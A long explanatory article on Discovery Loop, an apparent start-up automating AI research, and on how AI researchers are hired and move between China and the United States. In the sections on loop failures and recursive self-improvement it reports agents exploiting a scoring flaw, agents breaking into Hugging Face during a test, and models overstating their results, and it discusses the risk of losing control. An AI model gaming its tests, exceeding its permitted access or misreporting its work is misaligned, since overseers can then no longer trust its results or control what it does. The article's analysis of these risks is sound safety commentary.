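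Wilson Sonsini (2026), the company's law firm, describes Discovery Loop as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its work affects. Anthropic has the same legal structure. This structure gives directors some legal protection if they turn down a profitable project, but it doesn't commit them to any particular safety measure.

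Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. The other investors included Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital, Google's parent company Alphabet, and more than 200 individuals, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. That is about $28 million per employee, and much of the money will presumably pay for computing. Google is also supplying computing power, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

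Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation, but Business Insider reported talks in August about raising roughly $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*).

A month later, 界面's *AI初创公司Discovery Loop据报寻求融资，估值目标500亿美元* (2026) gave $50 billion as the target valuation for a new round, and warned that the terms could change and that the company might not get that price. In October VnExpress, citing Business Insider, wrote that the first round had valued the company at $50 billion. VnExpress seems to have reported the target as a completed deal. The difference is large, because $1.2 billion would buy 12 per cent of a company worth $10 billion but only 2.4 per cent of one worth $50 billion.

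### From one experiment to the next

Discovery Loop's website describes research as a cycle in which people propose an experiment, run it, examine the results and refine their approach. The company wants software to carry out the whole cycle. It has not published its design, but a loop working on Chen's old problem, how to combine the outputs of a model's sublayers, might go like this:

1. An agent reads the current code and the results of earlier experiments, then proposes a change, such as giving each output a fixed weight.
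2. It writes the code and checks that the program runs.
3. Other agents do the same with different ideas, and the system trains a small model for each one on whatever chips are free.
4. A program measures each model's loss and speed.
5. The agents drop the changes that failed, combine or adjust the promising ones, and start another round.

Moonshot AI's researchers went through much the same process by hand when they developed Attention Residuals.

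Automation saves waiting time. *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (DeepTech深科技, 2026) reports an example Dean gave on stage with Li, in which an experiment finishes at two in the morning but the researcher doesn't see the results until eight. An automated system could read the results and start the next experiment immediately. For a ten-hour experiment, that would shorten each round from 16 hours to ten, so the laboratory could run 1.6 times as many rounds.

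Running experiments in parallel lets the company test more ideas, but if 1,000 experiments start together, the agents have to plan them all from the same earlier knowledge. Splitting them into ten rounds of 100 takes ten times as long but lets the agents learn from each round before planning the next. A good system has to balance speed with learning between rounds.

Dean writes that the company built four systems of its own within days of launching:

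- The version control system records every change to the code. Thousands of agents can try variations without overwriting each other's work, and a researcher can recover the exact code behind any result.
- The distributed file system keeps training data, saved models and results on many machines, so that an experiment can run wherever there is a free chip.
- The cluster scheduler assigns experiments to chips. A scheduler of this kind can also stop a run that is going badly and give its chips to another.
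- The coding harness is the software around the language model. It shows the model the relevant files, lets it edit and run them, and returns the output.

Existing products do all four jobs. According to Dean, building its own systems gives the company complete control over how people and agents write changes and over when and where experiments run. It also lets the company improve the systems automatically based on what it observes. For example, if the scheduler often leaves chips idle, an agent can propose a new scheduling rule and test it as it would a new model design.

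Dean told his August audience that researchers used to reimplement methods from the text of a paper and often got very different performance, because no paper can include every detail. The failed outside tests of Attention Residuals look like recent examples. A loop that stores the exact code with each result avoids this problem, at least inside the company.

He also described a mistake with TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning software. The team invited outsiders to add features to a shared directory, which ended up with five or ten versions of the same thing, and developers no longer knew which to use. Agents produce code much faster than volunteers do, so Discovery Loop will need strict rules about which changes to keep.

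### What is new about the method

Computers have searched for better model designs for years. When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a loop called autoresearch, some critics said he had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of automated methods that includes neural architecture search. According to Fortune (2026), AutoML systems usually choose changes through random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what might help.

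Dean made a similar comparison in his conversation with Li. Ten years ago, he said, researchers had to write complicated programs to specify which designs a search could consider, whereas now they can describe a goal in ordinary language. An older system that searched over layer widths could not have found Attention Residuals unless someone had already included weighted averages among its options. An agent that can write any program doesn't have this restriction, but it can also waste compute in many more ways.

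Other groups are also automating research. A group at UC Berkeley has built several tools for automated search on computer systems problems, and a common interface for these and similar tools from other groups. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that agents already control part of the computing power Google uses to develop the next Gemini models. Since others can build the basic loop, any advantage for Discovery Loop will have to come from its staff, infrastructure and choice of problems.

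### Why model design and GPU kernels come first

A GPU kernel is an almost ideal problem for an automated research loop. A program can compare the kernel's output with that of a slow but reliable version and then time it, often in seconds, and nobody has to judge whether the result is interesting. Tests of model design take longer, but they also produce a number, the loss. Chen's two fields at Moonshot AI were kernels and model design.

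By contrast, an agent that proposes a new material has to wait for a person or machine to make it. Dean told Li that laboratory equipment, measurement and the materials themselves limit the speed of such research. Discovery Loop is therefore starting with machine learning and hardware design, where the whole cycle can run on computers.

A competitor's results provide some evidence that the approach works on these problems. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, has a system that set records on three benchmarks, according to posts collected in Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026). One benchmark measures how quickly a small language model can be trained to a fixed loss, and another measures the speed of GPU kernels. The claims come from the company, but Socher said it was releasing the discoveries so that others could check them.

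Discovery Loop says on its website that its approach will solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering, and that its eventual targets include better medicines and cheap solar energy. Dean was more cautious in the launch announcement that Jacobs reprinted, writing that the approach could help with important subproblems of such challenges. His claim is easier to believe, because developing a medicine, for example, includes some steps that a computer can score and others, such as clinical trials, that take years.

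### Where a loop can go wrong

Choosing the right measure is hard, even in machine learning. A loop instructed only to reduce the loss would have chosen the version of Attention Residuals with queries calculated from the text, which Moonshot AI rejected as too slow. Somebody has to decide how much extra loss to accept for a given gain in speed and build that into the score.

An agent may also find a way to raise its score without doing the task. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its automated system had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Users soon found that some were slower. The company then admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing program to avoid the check for correct answers.

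In July 2026, more capable agents from OpenAI went further and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Keeping the scoring program on separate machines and having people read the winning code both help, but people cannot read every change if the loop produces thousands.

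An improvement can also disappear in larger models. If Moonshot AI trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the K3 run took about as much compute as 300,000 of the half-billion-parameter runs in Jonathan Su's tests of Attention Residuals. A loop therefore has to search with small models. Suppose a change lowers the loss by 0.03 at 100 million parameters, 0.02 at 300 million and 0.01 at 1 billion. It helps at all three sizes, but if the trend continues, the benefit will be gone by about 3 billion.

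In the Tencent study, most of the 19 changes to the transformer did not carry over to models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A loop can guard against this by testing changes at several model sizes, as Moonshot AI did, but only for the few changes that justify the extra compute.

Even when the measure is perfect, chance can make useless changes look like improvements. If agents test 1,000 useless changes with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 50 will pass. Suppose the agents also test 20 changes that really help, and each test detects a real improvement 80 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the system retests the changes that pass each round.

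| | Useful changes left | Useless changes left | Share of winners that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| After one test | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| After two tests | about 13 | 2 or 3 | 84% |
| After three tests | about 10 | 0 or 1 | 99% |

After one test, three out of four apparent discoveries are false. The second test removes nearly all of the false ones and adds little work, since it covers only 66 changes instead of 1,020. Retesting also throws away some real improvements, so the company has to decide how many it is willing to lose.

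The winners' scores will also be too high. In Jonathan Su's experiments, repeated runs of the same model differed in loss by about 0.001. With that much variation, the luckiest of 1,000 useless changes would appear to lower the loss by about 0.003. On Moonshot AI's curve for ordinary models, that is equivalent to 3 per cent more compute. A company that adopted 20 such flukes would wrongly believe it had become over 80 per cent more efficient. Attention Residuals lowered the loss by about 0.02 in most of Moonshot AI's tests, far more than such luck could explain.

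### The claims of 5,000 loops and tenfold productivity

In his December post, Dean wrote that Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. Reuters' *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026) repeated the number but did not check it independently.

It is unclear what the company counts as a loop. DeepTech reported in early November that Dean had spoken of about 20 loops running at the time. The company had existed for 119 days when he gave the figure of 5,000, an average of 42 a day. With 20 always in progress, each would have lasted about 11 hours, which is possible for small experiments. But Dean may have meant 20 long-running projects in November and 5,000 single cycles in December, or the company may have expanded quickly.

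In any case, the number measures activity. If each loop had tested one change and none had worked, a 5 per cent false-positive rate would still have produced about 250 apparent successes. It would be more useful to know how many changes still worked when retested, how much compute they saved and whether they worked in a large model. The company says it has shown early results to a small group of other companies, but none has commented publicly.

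Dean also claims that, by various metrics, the staff are "at least 10x as productive per person" as what the company has seen elsewhere. He does not name the metrics or the comparison, and some metrics could be impressive without meaning much. A small company with a lot of computing power will run many experiments per employee, and agents can write large amounts of code whether or not it is useful.

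Part of the gain may also come from having a small, new team rather than from automated research. Forty-three carefully chosen people with no customers, old code or other departments to consult should get more done per person than the staff of a large company. Dean said in August that small teams avoid coordination overhead. A fair test would compare Discovery Loop with an equally new and well-funded team that used ordinary coding assistants.

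The claim still has some basis. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months, so it roughly doubled between Discovery Loop's launch and its December announcement. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. A tenfold gain is quite plausible for a job such as speeding up a kernel.

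Inventing a new method is harder. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Both had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

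This result is awkward for Discovery Loop because Epoch AI's task had a measurable outcome. An agent can use an automatic score to check whether an idea worked, but it still has to come up with the idea. The overstated reports are also a concern because a loop that bases its next experiment on an agent's own summary could build on gains that never existed.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the study suggests that agents can build and run experiments well before they can be trusted to draw conclusions from them. This is a good reason for Discovery Loop to keep experienced researchers involved.

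None of these studies tested Discovery Loop's own system, whose agents may do better with custom tools and more computing power. The best outside estimate of AI's effect on a whole laboratory is METR's estimate for Anthropic. DeepTech reported that, on a set of tasks with clear measures, METR calculated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR thought the use of AI in research was probably an important reason for the speedup, but found that AI was not yet doing highly significant research by itself at the key stages of training.

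Discovery Loop's long-term goal is to make experts 20 to 50 times as productive, but even if it succeeds, the rate of discovery may rise by much less. If every researcher at a company planned ten times as many experiments but the company had no more chips, most of the experiments would have to wait.

### Recursive self-improvement

In August, according to VnExpress, Dean said the company's immediate task was to work towards recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI automates the development of better AI. He explained in his later conversation with Li that not all self-improvement counts as recursive. The process is recursive only if the improvements make the agent itself a better researcher, so that it finds the next improvements more easily. An agent that tries out different designs for a model that reads medical scans and keeps the most accurate one improves that model without getting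 better at research.

By that definition, Discovery Loop is attempting RSI but has not shown that it has succeeded. Its agents work on the company's own models and infrastructure. A faster scheduler lets them run more experiments, which is a weak form of recursion. The stronger form would require the loops to produce a better model and the company to use that model in its agents. Dean wrote in December that the company was "starting to close the loop", but did not say which form he meant.

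The case for automating AI research is that it could speed up research in every other field. If an improved system can do in a month what used to take a year, people could get better medicines and cheaper clean energy sooner. Machine learning is also a sensible field in which to learn how to automate research, because the company can use each improvement itself and notice quickly if it fails. Other laboratories are pursuing the same goal, so Discovery Loop could not prevent recursive self-improvement by staying out. However, each well-funded company that joins puts more pressure on the others to hurry, which weakens this last argument.

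Li, whom the company later listed as an investor, told Dean that Silicon Valley uses the term too loosely. She asked how much technical basis the idea of endless acceleration had. Dean agreed that it was unrealistic, because computers still need time to train models and run experiments.

Dean is right that progress cannot become infinitely fast, but that leaves open how fast it could get. Suppose a new model takes 100 days to develop, 60 for computing and 40 for work that agents could speed up. If each generation of agents halves the time for that work, successive models take 100, 80, 70 and 65 days, and none takes less than 60 as long as the computing time stays fixed. But the loops are meant to find methods that need less compute, and one that needed a fifth less would cut the 60 days to 48.

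The safety objection does not depend on infinite speed. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and so leave human intelligence far behind. He thought such a machine would be the last invention we would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Critics today worry that nobody knows how to guarantee that docility, and that automated research would leave less time to find out.

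Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made that case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems and that safety research was lagging. Dawn Song, who interviewed Dean on 7 August, was a co-author. Hinton later invested in Discovery Loop, but he has not publicly explained how his investment fits with his warnings.

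Automated research can also produce more changes than people can check. At 42 loops a day, Discovery Loop's 43 employees could still examine about one each. With 50 times as many loops and the same staff, most changes would go unread, or other AI systems would have to review them. If an agent learned to cheat on its tests, the company might then use the agent's flawed results to build its successor.

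Dean advises treating RSI as an engineering problem, with experiments, evaluation and feedback. That is reasonable, but it works only if the evaluation can detect the dangerous failures. Measuring only speed and loss will not reveal that a model has become less honest. Automated research may also improve accuracy and speed much faster than honesty, because they are much easier to score.

BNN Bloomberg reported on 30 November that Anthropic, a competitor, would impose a waiting period on AI self-improvement under a plan outlined by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Discovery Loop has announced nothing similar. The company says on its website that it wants AI to be a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity", and Dean repeated its public-benefit aim in a December post. Neither the website nor the post explains what the company's agents may access, who approves changes to the agents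 themselves, or what would make the company stop a loop.

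## Why AI companies compete for researchers like Chen

For a company that spends heavily on compute, one good method can be worth many times a researcher's pay. This helps explain why American companies have reportedly offered a few young researchers a million dollars or far more. But the evidence about pay is weak, and pay explains only part of why researchers move between China and the United States.

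### What one method can be worth

Suppose a company plans a training run that would cost $100 million. With a method that saves 17 per cent, roughly what Attention Residuals save after accounting for the slowdown, it can train an equally good model for $83 million, and it saves again on every similar run. Inventing the method costs the same whether the company uses it once or ten times, so the biggest spenders gain the most from a good researcher and can afford to pay the most. At a company that spends $1 billion a year on training, even a 1 per cent saving is worth $10 million a year.

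One person rarely deserves credit for the whole saving, and the company might have found the method later anyway. Suppose the company would have needed another year to find it, does two runs in that year, and three researchers share the credit equally. Each researcher has then saved the company about $11 million. Most hires never produce a method this good. If one in ten does, the company can expect to save about $1.1 million per hire, so an offer of $1 million would only just make sense. With five runs a year instead of two, the same offer would be well below the expected saving of $2.8 million.

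### Why hire the author of a published method

Discovery Loop could have used Attention Residuals without hiring Chen. Moonshot AI published the method seven months before he announced his departure, and several outside teams have made it work without hiring any of its authors. The $17 million is therefore the method's value to anyone who uses it, not Chen's value to a new employer.

Chen knows things that the Attention Residuals paper leaves out. When Tencent's researchers tested the design, their models got much worse, and someone who had worked on the original might have found the fault quickly. Chen also knows which other designs failed. The paper and Jianlin Su's memoir describe some of them, but researchers who try every design they can think of usually write up only a few. If each failed attempt costs $50,000 in compute and a week of work, a team that skips 20 of them saves $1 million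 and almost five months.

Chen may not be free to share all of this. Employers usually require staff to keep unpublished code and results confidential after they leave, and the terms of his contract with Moonshot AI are not public. He can still use his general skills, such as writing fast kernels and judging which ideas are worth an expensive test.

Knowledge of one method also goes out of date. Other researchers published at least five modified versions of Attention Residuals within months, so a new employer is mainly paying for what Chen will do next. His record is promising but short, with shared credit for one major paper. He is young, but he may not stay for decades, since he left Moonshot AI after less than a year.

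### The million-dollar offers

The pay figure most often linked to Chen comes from an October post by the investor Deedy Das about an unnamed 17-year-old. Yang Liang reports that, according to Das, the teenager had five offers from leading AI laboratories in San Francisco, each worth about $1 million or more. Das also wrote that the teenager had taught himself AI using language models and interned at a top AI company for a year.

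Readers noticed that this fits Chen, but Das did not name him, and the $1 million figure is hard to interpret anyway. Yang Liang does not say whether it was a year's pay or the total for several years, or how much of it was in shares. Spread over four years, $1 million is only $250,000 a year. The article also doesn't cite an offer letter or name any of the five laboratories, so we can't tell whether Discovery Loop was one of them.

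Other reported offers have been far larger. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had led the development of the AI chatbot Molmo, initially rejected $125 million from Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*, which cites The New York Times. Meta then offered him about $250 million, reportedly over four years, according to Kanchwala's *Meta Offers ₹2,182 Crore To 24-Year-Old AI Genius* (2025). That would be about $62 million a year. A 2025 opinion column from the Indian newspaper Mint, carried by Magzter, mentions reported signing bonuses of $100 million for senior staff Meta wanted to hire from rivals.

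These figures come from press reports, not published contracts. They also cover a few of the industry's most sought-after people, so they are a poor guide to what a typical researcher earns. But if the figures are roughly right, an offer of $1 million to a teenager with an important paper is not surprising.

The stated value of shares may also be much more than staff at private companies ever receive, because they often cannot sell when they want to. In Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026), a former OpenAI researcher says that his $700,000 of shares is overvalued.

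Discovery Loop is also private, and press reports have put its actual or hoped-for valuation at anywhere from $10 billion to $50 billion. Two people could therefore honestly value the same offer of 0.01% of the company at $1 million and $5 million.

Public programmes in China pay much less than the American offers. The Economist, in a March 2026 analysis of where AI researchers train and work, reports that schemes such as the Qiming Plan offer returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing. The comparison is not quite fair, because a national programme has to recruit many people while Meta was bidding for a handful. Nobody has reported what Moonshot AI paid Chen.

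### Hiring researchers from school

China Newsweek wrote in August that barriers of age and experience in AI research are steadily falling, and used Chen as its example. There is good reason to expect this, because a school student can now read the same papers as a professional, ask a chatbot to explain them, and publish work that experts can check. The student usually lacks enough compute to test ideas on large models, which a company can provide. In return, the company gets to know a promising researcher years before its competitors start recruiting at universities.

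This practice may not be particularly Chinese. Tilde Research, an American company, took Chen on in July 2025, four months before Moonshot AI did. The laboratories that made offers to Das's teenager were also American. Chen's case shows that companies in both countries will hire someone of school age, but not how many they hire.

The best argument for hiring this way is that it lets able students work on problems that interest them instead of collecting qualifications. Chen wrote on his blog that for a few weeks in 2024, after he dropped the activities he disliked, he learned purely out of curiosity and not to prove himself. If an employer can judge a student's code and technical writing directly, waiting four years for a degree may add little.

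The main argument against following Chen's path is that students may give up too much for a small chance of success. Chen wrote that he sometimes worried he was doing something meaningless while his classmates prepared their university applications. His choice worked out, but if 1,000 students did the same and five got research jobs, journalists would write about the five. China Newsweek stresses that Chen was not a child prodigy and never skipped a year of school. This is a useful correction to the idea that he was born a genius, but it could also make his path look easier to follow than it is.

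Working conditions are another concern. There is no sign that Tilde required Chen's 15-hour days, but a 16-year-old may find it harder than an adult to tell when enthusiasm has turned into overwork. Publicity also brings pressure, and Chen's request that people not "create gods" suggests that he was aware of it.

### How researchers move between China and the United States

The best-known counts cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the world's largest AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, examined samples from 2019 and 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines The Economist's results with earlier figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study.

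| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | about half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, share who stayed there | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree, share who had returned | 12% | not given | 28% |

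The American share fell even though the number of authors at US institutions appears to have grown. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and roughly 5,000 in 2025, and the average paper in the samples had more authors in 2025. Scaling up the samples suggests that the number of authors rose from about 3,000 to 11,000 at US institutions and from about 600 to 13,000 at Chinese institutions, counting anyone with two papers twice.

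The Economist calculates that researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend continues. Repeating the changes of the last three years would give China a 46 per cent share and the United States 22, which is close to that ratio. But the trend may already be slowing, because China's share rose by 17 points between 2019 and 2022 and by only 9 in the next three years.

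Conference papers also give a somewhat distorted picture. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at secretive laboratories. Someone who leaves a Chinese university for OpenAI and stops publishing is no longer counted.

Sheehan and Zhuang avoided part of this problem by following individuals. They took the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were studying or working at US institutions, and looked up where they were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample was small, the true share who stayed could easily be a few points higher or lower, but it was clearly a large majority.

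This is compatible with the table because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already settled in the United States, whereas the table includes many younger researchers who never left China. The United States can keep most of the researchers it has attracted while attracting fewer new ones.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year, so about half of the total decline happened in that year. The accompanying chart shows net flows (arrivals minus departures), so some of the fall may be due to people leaving. The American net figure was still positive and larger than that of any other country in the comparison.

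Stanford HAI also says the United States has more AI talent than any other country. But the data firm Digital Science, quoted by The Economist, says China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The two organizations are probably counting different people. Nearly half of the Chinese researchers in Digital Science's data are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West.

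A third approach is to study one company. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They had career histories for 271, of whom 145 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70 per cent ended up in China.

That last figure cannot be compared with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only ten in 100 returned, because Johnston and Zegart started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, most of whom were bound to be in China. Their study is more useful for checking a claim made in a Brookings commentary. *Why China is winning in tech* claims that talent that never left the country is building China's most advanced AI. At DeepSeek, little more than half of the researchers with known histories had never left. The claim is also not true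 of Moonshot AI's founder, or of Chen, who had worked in California before Moonshot AI hired him.

The NeurIPS figures use the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin, so Chen, who joined both companies without a degree, would not fit easily into them. If he had finished his degree at Carnegie Mellon, he would have counted as American. These counts will become less reliable if companies begin to hire many researchers straight from school.

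Chen's move shows that China's leading laboratories still lose some of their best young researchers, but not that departures are becoming more common. For that, we would need to know how many others left Moonshot AI for American companies, how many came the other way, and how both numbers compare with earlier years. Yang Zhilin's return to China doesn't establish a trend either. Both men are in the news because their work succeeded, so they are not a random sample of the people who faced a similar choice.

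### Why Yang Zhilin returned and Chen left

Yang Zhilin finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019 after four years, about two fewer than usual. Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have gone to Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a postdoctoral researcher, Zijing Wu writes in The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a commentary from the Financial Times. He went back to China instead. (Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, but that is when he founded Moonshot AI.)

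After Kimi K3 came out, some Americans blamed immigration policy for the loss of its creator, Yang Zhilin. Russ Salakhutdinov, who supervised Yang's doctorate, disagreed. Combs reports in *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* that Salakhutdinov remembered Yang as "quite determined to go back and build a start-up". Yang had said he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't try. Salakhutdinov was recalling conversations from about seven years earlier, though he knew Yang well at the time. But he also said that the immigration process can be intimidating and uncertain even for the best graduates.

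The strongest evidence for his account is that Yang Zhilin turned down a job in Apple's Beijing office and started his own company, according to 天下事's *苹果、谷歌都没留住月之暗面创始人，英媒：为什么美国正在失去中国AI人才？* (2026), a Chinese translation of Wu's commentary. The job would have let him work for a rich American company while living in China, without needing a US visa.

Wu argues that China now offers founders better opportunities. Several founders told Wu that starting a company there was easier because they had more contacts, knew the culture and had more skilled people to recruit. One said that investors would value his company at least ten times as highly in the United States, but that he had a better chance in China of building the technology he wanted. Young researchers who had returned or moved back and forth gave The Economist similar reasons, including jobs, interesting work and being near their families,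 though some complained of long hours and fierce competition. Researchers who stayed abroad might weigh these things differently.

Sheehan and Zhuang give more weight to American policy, though they also mention China's growing appeal. They write that since 2018, actual and proposed limits on student visas have left many Chinese researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees and stay to work. Prosecutors charged several researchers in high-profile cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The Economist reports that, more recently, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it about researchers' links to institutions in China.

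These pressures probably explain the fall in arrivals better than they explain departures. Most of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in the United States throughout. They already had jobs and homes there, while a student in Beijing has less to lose by choosing a Chinese university.

Pay draws researchers both to China and to the United States. China has become more competitive by offering good salaries, research funding and relocation packages, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, which summarises a New York Times article. But the largest reported offers came from American companies, and many went to people who had studied in China. The column in Mint says eight of 12 new recruits to Meta's superintelligence team had degrees from mainland Chinese universities.

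Others care most about the work itself. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes a graduate student who uses AI in biology and visited the recruiting booth of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, at NeurIPS in San Diego. The student said ByteDance was one of the few companies using AI to speed up scientific discovery. Discovery Loop, an American company, has much the same aim, so someone with that interest could reasonably work in either country.

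Chen said he wanted to explore and liked the people around him in California. These reasons are also about the work, and they fit a move from a company of about 300 people to one with 43. He could also have moved for money, which people rarely mention in a farewell post. But the reasons he gave have little to do with either country's policies.

The policy dispute is partly about which researchers the United States is losing. Some people in Silicon Valley want to give a green card to everyone who earns a doctorate in AI. Wu replies that this overlooks how many researchers China now trains itself. Johnston and Zegart distinguish two problems: American universities train people who then leave, and China produces experts who never come. Green cards for graduates could help only with the first. Sheehan and Zhuang recommend better teaching in American schools, research grants and more certainty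 about visas, which together address both.

A green card might have made it easier for Yang Zhilin to found a company in the United States, but he wanted to build it in China. The green card proposal would not have applied to Chen, who has no doctorate, and he went to work for an American company anyway.
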